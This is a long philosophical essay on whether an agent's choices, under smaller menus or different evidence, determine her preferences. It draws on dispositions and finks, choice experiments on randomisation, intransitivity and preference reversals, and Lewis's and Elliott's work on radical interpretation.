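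This is harder to imagine for the 83rd and 84th options, because the agent would have to forget 82 things he would rather do, including some as obvious as staying where he is, without forgetting anything that affects how he compares the remaining two. To say what he must remember, we again need to know which of his beliefs affect that comparison. His conditional credences would let us specify these beliefs without mentioning his preferences, but the interpreter doesn't know those credences yet. The reply also gives up part of Elliott's model, in which agents change their beliefs only by conditionalising on evidence and so never forget anything.

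### Dispositions that disappear when tested

The remaining reply appeals to Ruth's current dispositions rather than those she would have if she had fewer options. Perhaps she is already disposed to choose cycling over the metro, although she wouldn't if they were her only options.

Philosophers have discussed similar cases involving physical objects. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* describes an example of Lewis's in which a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass. He leaves it alone unless someone strikes it, in which case he instantly casts a spell that makes it sturdy. The glass seems to be disposed to break when struck, yet it wouldn't break if someone struck it. C. B. Martin had earlier described a device called an electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it, or, set in reverse, makes a live wire dead. Philosophers use the word "fink" for something that changes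 a disposition when that disposition is tested.

A mask blocks the effect of a disposition without removing the disposition. Bubble wrap can stop a glass from breaking, but the glass is still fragile. Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that we need to distinguish masks from finks to explain why something didn't happen. The sorcerer's glass, which is a case of finking, survives because it is no longer fragile, whereas the wrapped glass survives because the wrapping interrupted the process that would have broken it.

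Ruth's case resembles a fink. She learns about the weather because her menu has shrunk, and this news removes her preference for cycling. Her case would be more like a mask if she still preferred cycling but walked to the metro station out of habit. It would then violate condition 4 instead of condition 3 (see "Whether choices show what the agent prefers").

If Ruth has a finkish disposition to choose cycling, her present dispositions might match her preferences even though her counterfactual choices don't. But the sorcerer is outside the glass, whereas Ruth's change of mind depends partly on her own tendency to regard road closures as a sign of storms. Ashwell (2010) reports that philosophers commonly think finks and masks can't be intrinsic to the thing that has the disposition. On that view, if something in Ruth would stop her choosing cycling from the pair, she is not disposed to choose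 it. Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept intrinsic ones too, at least if typical dispositions are themselves intrinsic. Turyn gives the example of being drunk, an internal state that interferes with some of a person's capacities. This seems right, since a drunk pianist hasn't lost her ability to play in the way that someone who never practises has. So intrinsic finks are not a decisive objection to the defender's reply.

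Hájek raises a different objection. He agrees that the sorcerer's glass is fragile but denies that it is disposed to break when struck. Because of the sorcerer, it is disposed to become sturdy. We could similarly say that Ruth prefers cycling but isn't disposed to choose it when her only other option is the metro, because she is disposed to change her mind about the weather. A preference would then be like fragility, which Hájek thinks we can't analyse as a disposition to give a certain response to a certain stimulus. If he is right, the defender can't recover Ruth's preferences by listing what she is disposed to choose from each menu.

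Even if Hájek is wrong about this, the defender has to explain how we can identify Ruth's present dispositions when her counterfactual choices don't reveal them. Lewis's solution for finks, as Hájek notes, involves an object's keeping an intrinsic property. Roughly, the sorcerer's glass is disposed to break because it would break if it were struck and kept its present structure. Ruth, however, has more than one relevant property this morning. She would cycle if she kept her credence of 0.6 in fine weather, but she would take the metro if she kept her tendency to regard closures as a sign of storms. The obvious reason to select the credence is that her preference for cycling depends on it, but then we have used her preference to choose the hypothetical case.

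A defender could try to exclude all such interference when describing the test, for example by saying that Ruth is disposed to cycle when cycling and the metro are her only options and nothing suggests a storm. Turyn calls this the strategy of getting specific and notes the philosopher Stephen Mumford's objection that infinitely many things can interfere with a disposition. The description would also have to exclude a fire in the metro, a bicycle race, a rumour about thieves, and anything else that might change how Ruth compares the two.

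Mumford suggested replacing the list with a requirement that conditions be ideal. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replied that everything would then be disposed to do whatever it could do. Even a piece of paper would break if someone dropped it in conditions ideal for breaking, but paper isn't fragile. Likewise, Ruth would choose cycling in conditions ideal for choosing cycling and the metro in conditions ideal for choosing the metro. If we instead required conditions ideal for revealing her present preference, we would need to know that preference to identify the conditions.

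A looser description of the circumstances is more promising. Turyn accepts that an interior designer can truly say that a television is disposed to break when dropped, while a construction worker can truly say that it isn't, because they have different circumstances in mind. Similarly, we might say that Ruth is disposed to choose cycling over the metro in ordinary circumstances, such as when her car is being repaired. That description doesn't mention her preferences, and it is probably what we mean in everyday conversation. But there are no ordinary circumstances in which a person's only options are the 83rd and 84th in her ranking.

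Even for Ruth's commute, the ordinary circumstances might give the wrong answer. Hájek argues that familiar objects often have what he calls minkish dispositions, which they might not display when tested. A fragile glass with one strong spot might survive a blow there, so it isn't true that it *would* break if struck. Ruth's choice between cycling and the metro similarly depends on why she can't drive, since she would cycle if her car were being repaired but take the metro if the roads were closed. We could say that she is disposed to choose whichever she would choose in most of these cases. Suppose she can't drive on ten mornings a year, seven because of repairs and three because of closures. She is then disposed to cycle, which matches her preference. If she buys a more reliable car that needs repairs on only one morning a year, she will take the metro on three of the four mornings when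 she can't drive, and we would have to say that she is disposed to take the metro. But on a morning when the roads are open and her credence in fine weather is 0.6, she prefers cycling to the metro whichever car she owns.

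## Whether choices show what the agent prefers

Suppose Ruth's preferences wouldn't change if she lost all but two of her options. Her choice between the two shows how she ranks them only if she chooses what she prefers (condition 4) and an observer can tell strict preference from a tie or a gap (condition 5). Ties and gaps can make condition 5 fail even for an agent who never makes a mistake.

### Ties and gaps

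If Ruth picks Thai food when her only alternative is Italian, she may prefer it. But she has to eat somewhere, so she may also pick it if she is indifferent or unable to compare the two. Elliott lists the difficulty of telling preference from indifference among the long-standing obstacles to inferring preferences from behaviour, and cites discussions by Savage (1954) and the philosopher Patrick Maher (1993).

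Savage suggested attaching a small bonus to one of the options. If the agent is indifferent, even a tiny bonus should decide the matter, whichever option it is attached to. Suppose the restaurants offer discounts. Here is what Ruth would choose if she preferred Thai food by the equivalent of €3, if she were indifferent, and if she couldn't compare the two meals:

| | No discount | €1 off Italian | €1 off Thai | €4 off Italian |
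|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers Thai by €3 | Thai | Thai | Thai | Italian |
| Indifferent | either | Italian | Thai | Italian |
| Cannot compare them | either | either | either | perhaps still either |

No single offer can establish indifference. If Ruth preferred Thai food by half a cent, a one-cent discount on the other option would change her choice, so she would seem indifferent to anyone who tested her with cents. To be sure she was indifferent, we would need to know that she would choose whichever option came with a bonus, however small, which involves infinitely many hypothetical offers. This hardly matters for predicting where she will eat, but it matters for the claim that the two rankings are identical.

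The test also assumes that she would notice the bonus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. Someone who likes her coffee unsweetened can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and may consider them equally good, although she prefers the first cup to the thousandth. Suppose she notices only differences of more than 50 grains. If we offer her two cups with the same amount of sugar and remove ten grains from one, she might still take either, just as someone who couldn't compare them might. Removing 60 grains would make her choose that cup, but a bonus that large could also outweigh a preference for the other option. For her, there may be no bonus that is both large enough to notice and too small to outweigh a preference.

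Real incomparability differs from indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* questions whether an agent should be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people living to sixty. Suppose Naomi can fund either a literacy programme or a health programme with these results, and can't rank them. If the literacy programme then adds a free dictionary, she prefers it to the original version, but she may still be unable to compare it with the health programme. If she had been indifferent between the original two programmes, transitivity would have required her to prefer the literacy programme with the dictionary to the health programme.

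Her choices from pairs would reflect this. She would be disposed to take either option when choosing between the plain literacy programme and the health programme, or between the health programme and the improved literacy programme. But she would always take the improved literacy programme over the plain one. Her counterfactual choice ranking is therefore not transitive, and neither is that of the traveller who couldn't compare Korea with Amsterdam or Brussels.

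However, this evidence disappears if Naomi has a rule of always funding literacy when she can't compare the options. Suppose she would judge the health programme better only if it helped at least five people, while Ruth thinks the literacy programme is better unless the health programme helps at least five. The two women would make the same choice at every number. Both would also pay a small fee to fund literacy, since Naomi can't compare literacy minus the fee with the health programme either and so follows her rule. They therefore seem to have the same dispositions but different preferences, as a counterexample to determination requires.

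A defender of determination could reply that having such a firm rule is the same thing as preferring literacy. That is plausible if Naomi adopted the rule because she cares more about literacy, but much less plausible if she adopted it to save time and would have been as happy with the opposite rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes preference gaps that an agent could fill in only one way, gaps that she could fill in several ways, and gaps that she could never fill. If Naomi has not thought about the two programmes, and reflection could lead her to only one ranking, her choice after reflection would reveal that ranking. If reflection could lead her to either ranking, asking her to choose may cause her to form the preference that the interpreter then records.

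Forcing people to choose hides all these differences, since the counterfactual choice ranking never has gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard preferences as judgments that explain choices, and many of them think a rational agent can have gaps in her preferences. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that she could fill these gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

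This matters to an interpreter who wants to use a representation theorem. Suppose Ruth prefers a bet that the Thai cook is in to a bet on 60 tickets out of a hundred, and prefers a bet on 80 tickets to the bet on the cook, but can't compare the bet on the cook with bets on numbers of tickets between 60 and 80. If the interpreter made her choose, she might pick the bet on the cook over bets on up to 70 tickets, for no particular reason. He would then conclude that her credence is about 0.7, although nothing in her mind is that precise. Her forced choices would satisfy the axioms, but the credence would be partly a product of his method.

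He could let her answer "no preference", but this adds another option to the menu. If she knows that he will toss a coin in response, she may give that answer because she wants the coin toss.

### Acting against preference

People often do things they don't want to do. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who would like wine with her dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. Jill acts against what Hausman calls her overall preference, which is for wine and takes account of most of what matters to her. But she prefers water in the sense he calls total preference, which takes account of everything that matters to her, including the promise.

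Preferences here are rankings of options all things considered, so they cover every motive, and choosing from duty doesn't violate condition 4. But this means Jill's choice reveals less about her. Fanciullo distinguishes being attracted to something from merely being disposed to get it, as when someone goes to the dentist despite loathing the thought of it. An observer who infers that Jill prefers water, all things considered, still doesn't know whether she would enjoy the wine.

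Weakness of will is harder to deal with. Suppose Jill drinks the wine while still judging that it would be better, all things considered, to keep her promise. If her strongest motive always counts as her preference, she preferred wine, and condition 4 holds, but only by definition, since any intentional act would satisfy it. If her preference is her judgment about what would be better, she has acted against it.

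We might still distinguish Jill from someone who thinks the promise is unimportant, even if both would drink the wine whenever it was in front of them. Jill might book a restaurant that doesn't serve alcohol, or ask her husband to order for her. Because of weakness of will, we can't infer her ranking of wine and water just from what she would do if they were her only options, but her choice dispositions as a whole may still determine her preferences.

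Some economists try to correct for such lapses by asking what people would choose if they were perfectly rational. Fanciullo objects that it is unclear how anyone could find this out, because real people are far from perfectly rational. An interpreter also has to know which of Jill's choices were lapses before he can correct for them, and whether drinking the wine was a lapse depends on what she prefers.

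### Different answers to the same question

In experiments, people often give different answers when they face the same two options again. If one choice revealed a stable preference, this would happen only when they were indifferent or couldn't compare the options. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015; a version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2017), participants chose between lotteries and received the result of one randomly selected round. In the first part, the same question came up several times, mixed in with others, without warning. In a later part, each question came up three times in a row, and participants knew this in advance.

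In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 90% of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once when the repetitions were far apart, and 71% did so even when the repetitions were consecutive and announced. For some questions, participants could pay a small fee to have a simulated coin choose between the lotteries, and 29% did this at least once. Nearly all the variation occurred in what the researchers call hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better.

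They also ran three shorter experiments, each with a single question asked three times in a row. Half the participants still varied their answers when the stakes were ten times higher. So did 34% when choosing between amounts of money at different times, and 42% when choosing between ways of dividing money among participants. Small stakes and a dislike of lotteries are therefore unlikely to fully explain the variation.

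Such results might occur because participants' preferences change from one question to the next. Participants might also have stable preferences but sometimes fail to pick the better lottery, or they might vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva favour this last explanation, because they would expect a mood or a mistake to carry over to an identical question seconds later. In a final questionnaire, 79% of participants who had given different answers when a question was repeated in a row said they had done so deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify.

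A simplified version of one model shows why someone might want to hedge. Suppose Ruth isn't sure how to evaluate a Thai and an Italian dinner. On one evaluation, Thai is worth 10 and Italian 2, and on another, the values are reversed. If she is cautious, she values each option by its less favourable evaluation. Each dinner is then worth only 2 to her, but a coin toss between them has an expected value of 6 on both evaluations, so she prefers the coin toss to either dinner.

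If Ruth answers the same question three times and one answer, picked at random, will count, she can create her own lottery. Answering "Thai" twice and "Italian" once gives her a two-thirds chance of Thai food. She has four such mixtures to choose from, ranging from certain Thai to certain Italian, and she may have a stable ranking of them. On this explanation, the experiment is evidence only against treating each answer as a separate choice between two dinners, not against stable preferences.

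The explanation is still a problem for representation theorems like Savage's. The expected utility of a coin toss between two dinners is halfway between the expected utilities of the dinners, so an agent who maximises expected utility never prefers the toss to both dinners. Consistent with this, Agranov and Ortoleva found that participants who varied their answers were also more likely to violate expected utility theory in another well-known test, devised by Maurice Allais.

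People also seem to randomise outside the laboratory. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) reports evidence from a German clearinghouse for university admissions, where students must submit several rankings of universities. Agranov and Ortoleva note that only one ranking matters in the end, but that a significant fraction of students submit conflicting rankings even without a strategic reason.

Later studies disagree about why answers vary. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the variation and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained it. Participants randomised when salient features of the lotteries conflicted, such as the probabilities of the best and worst outcomes. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney used an experiment to separate three explanations of why people mix their choices. Randomness in choice itself explained most of the observations,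 while incomplete preferences and a taste for mixtures of risks each explained only a small share. If Adeney is right, gaps in people's rankings are not the main reason they vary their answers. The experiments also don't yet justify attributing all the variation to a stable preference for mixing, and participants' later accounts of their motives don't settle the question.

### Recovering a ranking from frequencies

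The counterfactual choice ranking makes poor use of varied answers. If Ruth were disposed to choose Thai food on 19 evenings out of 20 and Italian food on the other, both would belong to C({Thai, Italian}), and the ranking would treat them as tied. Economists often use the frequencies instead. In a random utility model, the agent maximises a utility function on every occasion, but the function varies from one occasion to another, perhaps with her mood or her information. The probability that she chooses x from a menu M is

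P(x, M) = the probability that u(x) > u(y) for every other y in M.

In one popular version, the utility of each option is the sum of a fixed value and a random disturbance. The disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. With a particular choice of distribution, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(x) − v(y))),

where v is the fixed value. Suppose Ruth chooses Thai food over Italian 73% of the time, and Italian food over cooking 73% of the time. The model gives a difference in fixed value of about 1 in each case. The difference between Thai food and cooking must then be about 2, so she should choose Thai over cooking about 88% of the time. We have recovered a ranking, and a prediction that could prove false.

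A similar method works if her preferences are stable but she makes mistakes. In the drift diffusion model that Agranov and Ortoleva consider, an agent receives a noisy signal at each moment about which of two options is better. She adds the signals up and chooses once the total reaches a threshold in favour of one option. The total at time t is

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(p) − u(q)) + ε(t),

where ε(t) is random noise and α determines how much the real difference in utility affects the signal. If that difference is large, she nearly always chooses the better option. If it is small, she chooses the better one only slightly more than half the time, but over enough repetitions the frequencies still show which it is.

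These methods need assumptions that the choices don't supply. One is that the disturbances don't favour either option. Suppose that on six evenings out of ten Thai food is worth 1 more to Ruth than Italian, and on the other four Italian is worth 10 more. She chooses Thai more often, but on average Italian is worth 3.4 more to her. Whether we say she generally prefers Thai food depends on whether we care about how often she prefers each food or by how much.

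Another assumption is that the random element is of the same kind on each occasion. Agranov and Ortoleva tested a random utility model in which the utility function stays fixed when the same question is asked several times in a row. Most people still varied their answers, which that model can't explain. They acknowledge that a model with a new disturbance for every question, even identical consecutive ones, would fit their data. They also found that differences in expected utility did little to predict how much people's answers varied. This is a problem for inferring the strength of a preference from how often someone chooses an option.

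If we drop the fixed values and allow any distribution of rankings, the frequencies may not even determine the distribution. Suppose Ruth's ranking is Thai, Italian, cooking, book on half of all evenings and Italian, Thai, book, cooking on the other half. Naomi's ranking is Thai, Italian, book, cooking on half of them and Italian, Thai, cooking, book on the other half. They choose each option equally often from every possible menu, but they never have the same ranking. Ruth prefers cooking to a book exactly when she prefers Thai to Italian, while Naomi prefers cooking exactly when she prefers Italian to Thai.

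We also can't infer what Ruth prefers tonight from frequencies alone. If her preferences vary with her mood, a record of many evenings shows how often she has each preference, but tonight may be unusual. We can use the record to infer what she prefers tonight if her preferences are stable and only her choices vary. Random utility models are therefore useful for predicting average behaviour, but an interpreter needs to know why her choices vary before he can use these models to determine her present ranking.

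### Choices that go round in a circle

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) seemed to show that some people have no transitive ranking to recover. In its main experiment he used these five gambles, which paid nothing if the participant lost:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
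| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky selected eight of eighteen students because a preliminary session suggested that they might choose in cycles. Each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, making 200 choices in all, with other questions in between. They had to pick one gamble each time, even if they were indifferent. Neighbouring gambles have nearly the same chance of winning, so a person who ignores small differences in probability will choose the larger prize and take a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. But the difference in probability between a and e is too large to ignore, and the same person may take e over a because e is more likely to win.

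Since the students didn't always give the same answer, Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a student chose it more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, should choose x over z at least half the time. *Intransitive and Transitive Preferences* explains that he collected the choices over a fairly short period and kept the context as constant as he could, to limit changes in preference. Some students seemed to violate the condition in the way he had predicted.

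Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that this test can make a perfectly consistent person look irrational. In their example, a student called Jim offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet, and she always picks the one nearer to where she has just been teaching. There are three possible places: the alumni centre, the business library and the coffee shop. Her rankings by distance are:

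| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

The agent has a transitive ranking every day. But over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle because her circumstances change, even though she never has cyclic preferences.

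Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, the probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose someone prefers x to y 90% of the time and y to z 90% of the time. Whenever she doesn't prefer x to z, she must also lack at least one of the other two preferences, and she lacks each only 10% of the time. So she must prefer x to z at least 80% of the time. If she chooses x over z only 70% of the time, she fails this test even though she passes Tversky's. Jim's adviser, who fails Tversky's test, passes this one because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1.

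Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequality to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, including some studies designed to produce cycles. They found no more violations than the roughly 5% their statistical test would produce by chance, and concluded that preferences generally seem to be transitive.

Their result shows that the data are compatible with transitive preferences, but the participants may not have had such preferences. Suppose someone stably prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, but makes a mistake in a third of her choices. Her choice frequencies will be the same as the adviser's, so they will also satisfy the triangle inequality.

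We might distinguish them by asking about all three pairs on the same day. If the adviser stayed in one building, her answers would never form a cycle, whereas the other woman's would a third of the time. But if the adviser were in a randomly chosen building for each question, her answers would form a cycle a third of the time too. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objects to the reanalysis's assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for each choice. He assumes instead that a person's true preferences stay fixed throughout a block of questions and that errors cause the variation within it. Researchers can then look at whole patterns of answers instead of separate frequencies.

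The evidence for cycles is mixed. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment did not find the pattern he described. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, review six replications and find that many individuals violate weak stochastic transitivity in ways that a model based on Tversky's explanation predicts. In their model, people compare gambles one feature at a time, and their preferences can be transitive or intransitive. *Testing Transitivity* (2021) notes that an apparent violation can come from errors, changing preferences or differences between people instead of a true cycle.

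Even true cycles wouldn't show that choices fail to reveal preferences. If someone really prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, her choices from the three pairs match her preferences, which may be stable even though they don't form a transitive ranking. The interpreter could still learn what she prefers in each pair, but he couldn't use a representation theorem to infer her credences and utilities, and he couldn't predict from her pairwise preferences what she would choose from all three.

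### Choosing and pricing

Different ways of asking about the same options can also produce conflicting answers. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had 173 students choose one bet from each of several pairs. In each pair, one bet offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large one. The students later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the bet they had rejected in every pair where they had chosen the likelier win.

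The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to show that this result was irrelevant to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they repeated the experiment with and without real payments. One of their bets had a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, and the other had an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Participants who chose the bet with the likelier win still put a higher price on the other bet 56% of the time when payments were hypothetical and 70% of the time when they were real.

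Suppose Ruth chooses the bet she is likelier to win, but would ask $3.50 to sell it and $5 to sell the other. If her prices are correct, she is indifferent between each bet and its price. Since she prefers $5 to $3.50, transitivity implies that she prefers the other bet, contrary to her choice. Either her preferences are intransitive or at least one of her answers doesn't express them.

In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded that reversals happen mainly because people set too high a price on the unlikely win, rather than because their preferences are intransitive. A natural explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they set a price, but focus more on the chance of winning when they choose.

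If Ruth prefers the likelier win and simply misjudges the price, her preferences can be stable, and only her prices are misleading. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more radical view, held by some psychologists, that people construct their all-things-considered preferences when asked for them, and that how the question is put influences those preferences. Ruth might then have had no preference between the bets until she chose or set a price. Reversals count against stable preferences only on this second interpretation, which the experiments don't establish by themselves.

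They do cause trouble for any interpreter who relies only on choices. Stating a price is also a choice, from a menu of possible prices, so a record of what Ruth would choose from every menu includes both her choice between the bets and her prices for them. According to the derivation, he should use her choice between the bets. But if he knows only her choices, he can't justify this by appealing to how she thinks about prices.

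### Adding an option nobody wants

Suppose Ruth is choosing between an excellent restaurant 25 minutes away and a decent one five minutes away. Someone suggests a third, 35 minutes away, with food slightly worse than the excellent restaurant's but better than the decent one's. The third restaurant is worse than the excellent one on both distance and food, but worse than the decent one only on distance. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that adding such a decoy could increase the share of people who chose the option that was better than the decoy in every respect, which is called the attraction effect.

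The random utility models described above can't produce this result if the distribution of utility functions stays the same. Whenever the excellent restaurant has the highest utility of the three, it also has a higher utility than the decent one, so the probability that Ruth chooses it from all three can't be greater than the probability that she chooses it from just those two. In general, adding an option to these models can reduce the probability that an existing option is chosen, but can't increase it.

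The effect is less general than it first appeared. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when they described the options with numbers, but generally not when people could see or taste what they were choosing. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect shouldn't be expected when people already have strong preferences or don't notice that one option is better than the decoy. Both sides may be right, since a table of two numbers makes the comparison with the decoy unusually obvious. If so, the effect is weak evidence about how people choose among familiar meals, but better evidence about how they choose when they have little information.

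Even where the effect is real, it has more than one possible explanation. The decoy may change people's beliefs, for example by suggesting that good restaurants are usually far away. Their preferences may then change while their values stay the same. People may also care about how an option compares with the others on the menu, in which case they may still have a stable ranking of options together with their menus. Or they may have no settled way of weighing quality against distance, and choose the excellent restaurant because it is easy to justify. Only this last explanation suggests that they had no stable preference between the two restaurants. If it applies to Ruth, what she would choose with only those two on the menu can't reveal how she ranks them now, because she hasn't yet ranked them.

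## What choices under different evidence can determine

An interpreter who wants to know how Ruth ranks cycling and the metro can keep all her options the same, including her car, and ask what she would choose if she had seen or heard something different. These evidence-counterfactual choices avoid the main difficulty with smaller menus, because the interpreter doesn't have to assume that her preferences would stay the same. He expects her beliefs to change and has a theory of how they would.

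### The facts Lewis allows the interpreter

Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the counterfactual ones. In a 1980 passage quoted in Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), Lewis says, roughly, that certain credences and values are Karl's because he is disposed to act as they would justify, and would also have been so disposed if his experiences had been different. In Elliott's example, Karl may have a fear of clowns because he would run away at the sight of red noses and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town.

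Lewis's 1983 article *New Work* states the requirement more exactly. The interpreter assigns Karl a credence function C, which represents his degrees of belief before he had any evidence, and a function V, which gives a value to each possible world. The pair fits if, whatever stream of evidence E Karl received, he would then do something with maximal expected value, calculated from V and from C conditionalised on E. The same pair must account for everything he does and everything he would have done given different evidence.

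An interpreter learns more from how someone would choose under different evidence than from actual behaviour alone. Suppose an onlooker sees Ruth walk into the Thai restaurant and also knows that she would have gone to the Italian place if there had been no van outside. If a superb Thai meal is worth 10 to her, a poor one 2 and an Italian dinner 3, the van's absence would have to lower her credence that the cook is there to below 0.125. If the Italian dinner is worth 7, her credence would only have to fall below 0.625. The onlooker can rule out every combination of beliefs and values that would have led her to choose the Thai restaurant whatever she saw.

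Critics such as Adam Pautz and Anandi Hattiangadi object that Lewis needs a separate account of what Karl experiences. People sometimes see what they expect to see, so the interpreter may have to know Karl's beliefs before he can say what Karl's evidence was. Elliott replies that Lewis meant to identify experiences and beliefs together. A state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also has the usual effects on belief and behaviour. This answers the charge of circularity, but the interpreter then has to solve for more unknowns at once.

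### Two commuters and a forecast

In the commuting example, Ruth prefers cycling to the metro and Naomi prefers the metro to cycling, but they would make the same choice from every menu. Driving is worth 8 to each of them, the metro 4, and cycling 10 in fine weather and 0 in a storm.

Now suppose they hear a forecast of fine weather. Both think the chance of this forecast is 0.8 if the weather will be fine and 0.2 if a storm is coming. With the roads open, Ruth's credence in fine weather rises from 0.6 to 0.86, which makes cycling worth 8.6, so she cycles. Naomi's rises only from 0.3 to 0.63, so she drives. Their choices after the forecast reveal a difference between them that couldn't be seen in their choices from the menus.

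But this works only because they trust the forecast equally. Suppose instead that Naomi trusts it more, and puts the chance of a fine forecast at 0.98 if the weather will be fine and 0.07 if there will be a storm. The only other possible forecast is storms. The table gives their credences in fine weather after each forecast.

| What they hear | Ruth | Naomi | Both choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads open, no forecast | 0.60 | 0.30 | Driving |
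| Roads open, fine forecast | 0.86 | 0.86 | Cycling |
| Roads open, storm forecast | 0.27 | 0.01 | Driving |
| Roads closed, no forecast | 0.20 | 0.20 | Metro |
| Roads closed, fine forecast | 0.50 | 0.78 | Cycling |
| Roads closed, storm forecast | 0.06 | 0.01 | Metro |

They would now do the same thing whatever they heard. Yet when the roads are open and there has been no forecast, Ruth still prefers cycling to the metro and Naomi still prefers the metro. While the roads are open, driving is always better than the metro, so how each woman ranks the metro against cycling doesn't affect what she does. It does once the roads close, but by then both have changed their minds about the weather.

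The interpreter might well find other evidence that would separate the women, such as a barometer reading. But he would also have to know how far each woman trusts barometers, which is another fact about her credences.

### Three obstacles and four options

Elliott lists three obstacles to inferring preferences from evidence-counterfactual choices. Two also affect choices from different menus: an agent's options depend partly on her beliefs, and her behaviour doesn't show whether the option she took was her only favourite or tied with others. The third affects only choices under different evidence, which show what the agent liked best at each time but don't compare options she had at different times. If Ruth cycles to work at eight and orders soup at one, we can infer that at eight she ranked none of her options above cycling and at one she ranked none above soup, but not whether she would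 rather cycle to work or have soup for lunch.

Elliott then sets these obstacles aside with three assumptions that he calls "recklessly implausible": the interpreter knows the agent's options without knowing her beliefs, the agent is never indifferent, and any option is available to her at any time. He argues that her choices would still not determine her preferences.

His example has four options, which we can take to be Thai food, Italian food, cooking and reading a book, and Ruth ranks them in that order. She chooses Thai food, which leaves six possible orderings of the other three. The interpreter could identify the right one from what Ruth would choose in two separate cases. If she learned exactly that she will eat Italian food, cook or read, she would choose Italian food, which leaves two orderings. If she instead learned exactly that she will cook or read, she would choose cooking,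 which leaves one of those two. She would choose this way because, in Jeffrey's theory, neither piece of news would change her ranking of the options it left open.

But she would have to learn one of these propositions and nothing else, and nothing she could see or hear is equivalent to either. Suppose she sees that both restaurants are dark and that a burst water main has flooded the street. Before seeing this, her credence that her water was on was 0.8. Cooking is worth 6 to her if the water is on and 1 if it is off, so its expected value was 5, compared with 4 for the book. Now she is sure that the water is off, so she reads. An interpreter who took this choice to reveal her original ranking would wrongly conclude that she had preferred reading to cooking.

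He might hope that such distortions would cancel out over many different streams of evidence. There is some basis for this in Jeffrey's theory, where the value of an option is an average of its values after each stream of evidence E that the agent might receive:

value(o) = Σ B(E | o) value(o and E).

But to use this formula, he would need to compare cooking and the book after every stream, including those that leave the restaurants open. After those streams she would go out, so he would learn nothing from her choice about how cooking and the book compare. He would also need to know how much better one was than the other after each stream, and he would need the weights B(E | o), which are credences he is still trying to discover.

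Elliott concludes that evidence-counterfactual choices reveal only "bits and pieces" of a preference ranking. This seems right, although the argument doesn't show that the pieces are unreliable. If the restaurants were dark because of a local holiday, Ruth would learn little about her kitchen, and her decision to cook would be good evidence that she had already preferred cooking. But the interpreter can't identify such cases without knowing what she takes the dark windows to mean.

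### When anything can be an option

A longer list of options doesn't make the interpreter's task easier, because he also has to compare each added option with the rest. For each pair of neighbours in the ranking below the top pair, he needs a proposition that sensory evidence can't supply. That means two such propositions for four options and 98 for a hundred.

Elliott also considers the extreme case, in which any proposition can be an option and any can be evidence. Ruth could then make any world actual, so she would always choose the best world that her evidence left open. The interpreter could use her choices under all possible evidence to work out how she ranks every world, but not how she ranks less specific propositions.

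Suppose there are only three worlds, A, B and C, worth 10, 6 and 0 to both Ruth and Naomi. Ruth's credences in them are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Naomi's are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The value of "A or C" is about 8.3 for Ruth (5 / 0.6) and about 1.7 for Naomi (1 / 0.6), so Ruth prefers "A or C" to B, and Naomi prefers B to "A or C". But both would choose A if they could, B if they learned that A was false, and C if they learned that A and B were both false.

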